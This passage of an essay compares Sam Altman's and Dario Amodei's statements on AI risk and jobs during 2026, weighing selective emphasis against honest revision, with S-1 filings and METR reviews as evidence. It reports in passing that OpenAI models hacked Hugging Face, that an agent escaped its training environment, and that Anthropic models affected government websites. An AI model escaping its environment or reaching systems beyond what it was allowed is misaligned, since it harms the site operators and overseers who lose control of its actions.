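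The change seems to have come quickly. In August, according to Windows Central, Altman regretted having made AI seem "scary". By mid-September he was telling Fortune that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast OpenAI moved. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes his November 30 post on X, which begins "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", and suggests that Altman is himself in a position to do something about it.

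This result calls for caution, partly because it rests on only six statements. If someone shuffled three calm statements and three worried ones at random, all the calm ones would come first in one shuffle out of 20, since there are 20 ways to choose their three places out of six. That would be moderately good evidence if the six were a random sample, but nobody chose them at random.

The subject of Altman's remarks also changed, from jobs and the economy in May and August to control of the models starting in October. He could have held the same views on both subjects all along. But his remarks on safety alone also became less reassuring. In July he called the chance of extinction "very low", and in September he said he didn't know how anyone could estimate it.

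He was still calm in August, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, so that incident can't easily explain why his tone changed between July and September. In September another agent got out of its training environment, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Such a pause sets the company back, so it is better evidence of a change of mind than any interview. But Coxon's resignation set off a public panic the same month, and a chief executive who still sounded relaxed would have looked foolish. He would have said much the same things to every audience whether he had honestly revised his view or only noticed the public mood.

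The timing of OpenAI's planned share sale also fits a less flattering account. Altman was calm in May, when the company was reportedly preparing to list that year. In September, Reuters reported in the same story that he had called a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable and had decided not to list in 2026. He may have felt freer to worry in public once the company was no longer about to sell shares. Or he may have put off the listing because he was worried. He hasn't given enough detail to tell which.

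### Amodei's record

Amodei's statements about jobs fit selective emphasis better. He was mostly hopeful when speaking with financial firms in May and worried in the essay he published a month later, although no major finding about the labor market came out in between.

He had also held both the hopeful view and the worried one for over a year. At the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, he said that programmers would become more productive as long as AI left them small pieces of the work, but that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems". He was optimistic about medicine and said he had "a fair amount of concern" about jobs. He made the argument about programmers to this foreign-policy audience before he forecast the loss of half of entry-level jobs. Its first half is the hopeful argument that Rogelberg treats as a dramatic evolution in May 2026.

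This is a mild case, because he also warned the financial firms of a "big disruption", though Rogelberg's article left that warning out. He doesn't always soften the message for business people, either. In January he had repeated his forecast about entry-level jobs on stage at Davos, where most attendees are business people and politicians.

Amodei clearly changed his mind about slowing down AI between January and September, and he admitted it to the same readers. This is what an honest revision should look like. Selective emphasis doesn't explain the change, because the audience stayed the same.

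The timing of his statements contradicts the idea that he toned down his warnings for the share sale. He was at his calmest on May 5, more than six months before Anthropic listed its shares on November 19. His September essay came out 68 days before the listing, and his second essay on slowing down came out 11 days after it. If he had been trying to reassure investors, his warnings should have softened as the listing approached.

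### The weeks around the listing

The same dates fit Serazio's account much better. Anthropic's loudest warnings came when the most people were deciding whether to buy its shares. On November 30, the day Amodei published the second essay, The Straits Times reported that the shares were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85.

That figure proves very little. The shares rose 8% that day, from about $91.50 to $98.85. They had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before, so they had already gained at least 10% from their low without the essay. An 8% move is not unusual for a new stock this volatile. Even if the essay caused the rise, investors may just have been relieved that Anthropic was delaying its next model by six weeks rather than six months.

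Anthropic also had less to fear from disappointed shareholders than most companies do. Its co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and independent trustees can choose a majority of the board. Investors who dislike talk of slowing down can sell, but they can't easily replace Amodei. He could therefore talk about slowing down with less risk to his job, whether he was sincere or advertising.

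Money may have affected what Amodei did more than what he said. The Reuters report in The Straits Times treats the choice of a 14-day wait, when Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points to a similar gap. By METR's estimate, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, while Amodei, its chief executive, was asking everyone to slow down. But he had named that acceleration as one of his reasons for asking, so he was not hiding it from his readers.

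### What Anthropic told investors

The S-1 allows a closer comparison because Anthropic wrote it in the same weeks as the essays, but for prospective investors. American law lets investors sue over statements in such a document that are false or leave out something important, so companies have good reason to list everything that might go wrong.

Anthropic spent 90 pages of its SEC filing on risk and wrote that its products could pose "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that it played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioned extinction only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* took its headline from the hopeful part. All three descriptions can be accurate,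 because most of the risk section in any S-1 is boilerplate and a single phrase about extinction is easy to miss in 90 pages that also cover lawsuits and chip supplies.

The largest difference between the S-1 and the essays concerns self-improving AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in October that its core business plan was "closing the loop", meaning getting AI to do the work of improving AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Five weeks later Amodei called full self-improvement dangerous and ill-advised.

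These statements don't strictly conflict. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum, and a company can plan to go far along it while promising to stop before the end. He also wants rules that bind everybody, which would remove the danger of losing to rivals. But someone who read only the S-1 would see self-improvement mainly as something Anthropic has to achieve, while someone who read only the essays would see it mainly as something Anthropic wants to restrain. This is the clearest example of selective emphasis in the record, because the S-1 and the essays discuss the same subject in the same season for different readers.

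Anthropic later made its S-1 more alarming. Its safety policy includes a threshold for when AI's help doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. In its first amendment to the S-1, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, on November 10, it said it already had. It based this on its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build, not on anything it had observed in current models.

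In a technical report dated only a day earlier, Anthropic had said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is going.

A company that only wanted to sell shares would be unlikely to have volunteered this nine days before its listing. The risk of a lawsuit partly explains the disclosure, because nobody sues a company over an unnecessary warning, while leaving out a known danger can be very expensive. METR had also published its findings five days before the second amendment, which would have made it awkward for Anthropic to keep saying "imminently". So the amendment shows that Anthropic will tell investors bad news when it faces both legal pressure and an outside evaluator's findings, but it's less informative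 about what the company would have said without them.

### The August risk report

There is better evidence on that question because Anthropic had written about the same threshold in August in two versions, a public one and a private one that METR later got to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

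METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, or 1.5% short of doubling. That gap is small for something so hard to measure. By Brinsa's account, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its own review, METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

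The public sentence accurately reflected Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about which side it was on. The emphasis was selective, and readers with less access got the calmer version.

Anthropic's rounding 1.97 down, three months before it listed its shares, is also evidence against the advertising theory. A company that wanted to impress investors with the frightening power of its technology would have rounded up. Anthropic most likely rounded down because passing a threshold in its own safety policy brings extra obligations and unwelcome questions, and because people who judge whether they have passed a threshold tend to give themselves the benefit of the doubt.

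The case is limited evidence about Amodei's own emphasis, because the risk report was a company document and it's unclear how much of the wording he chose. A few weeks later, he told the public that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, so if he was hiding the acceleration, he didn't do so for long. METR also notes that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from its November assessment has several plausible interpretations, and that both organizations are very unsure how to combine it.

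### Complaints from Washington

In October 2026, lawmakers told Axios that AI executives too often alternate between talking about prosperity and doom, sometimes within one public appearance (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*).

The complaints came from both parties but pointed in different directions. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to object to his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, thought that Altman and others were too relaxed, and accused them of asking the world to accept some bad things for the sake of the technology's benefits. Senator John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public. (Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, was angrier about the industry's political money and its closeness to President Trump than about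 its mixed messages.)

If the executives are tailoring their message to politicians, they are doing it badly. Promising prosperity and warning of doom in the same speech also counts against the charge that they tell each group what it wants to hear, because one audience hears both messages, though the combination may be confusing.

A more serious complaint from officials was that Amodei attended a meeting with Trump on September 29 without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on October 8 and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Axios. Anthropic says that it briefed the White House and the agencies concerned once it had finished its reviews. The meeting was only nine days before the company told officials, so the reviews may well have been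 unfinished, but Amodei could have mentioned that they were under way, if he knew about them.

Curi reports that regulators wonder why the companies keep releasing bad news on Friday nights and important essays at weekends. They can't tell whether the companies are quietly correcting damaging stories before selling shares or just have inexperienced staff. Amodei's September essay came out on a Saturday, but he published the second on a Monday, when nobody could have expected it to go unnoticed.

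A safety bill that Anthropic put forward that autumn gives some support to the suspicion that the companies want rules that suit themselves. It would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed, and it counted an incident as catastrophic only if at least 50 people died. One of Anthropic's senior policy staff later took back parts of it. Anthropic says it still opposes overriding state laws unless there are rigorous federal ones, and Curi notes that California and other states also define AI catastrophes by the number of deaths. The confusion over the bill suggests that Anthropic is not skilled at steering Washington.

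### Limits of the comparison

Journalists chose most of these statements because they were striking. Rogelberg quoted Amodei on the expanding 10% but left out the warning about disruption that Amodei gave at the same event, which made the contrast with his earlier forecast look sharper than it was. The public usually sees only two or three sentences of an hour-long interview, so a speaker who gives every audience the same balanced message can seem to swing between extremes.

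The audiences also overlap. A banker can read Amodei's essays on the morning they come out, and Altman's podcasts are on YouTube. Anyone telling different audiences different stories would be relying on people not to check, though often they don't. Only private audiences, such as investors in a closed meeting, would be truly separate, and what the two men say there seldom becomes public, so the two versions of the August report are unusually valuable.

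A better test would use full transcripts with the names, dates and venues removed. Several people could rate each passage's tone on jobs and on safety separately, before anyone checks whether the ratings vary with the audience or the date. Sworn testimony to Congress would be worth including because witnesses can face legal penalties for lying there too. Even a perfect version of this test would show only what the speakers stressed, not why.

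When OpenAI eventually sells shares to the public, it will have to file its own S-1. Readers can then make another comparison by checking how much of a document meant for investors covers Altman's limits on superintelligence.
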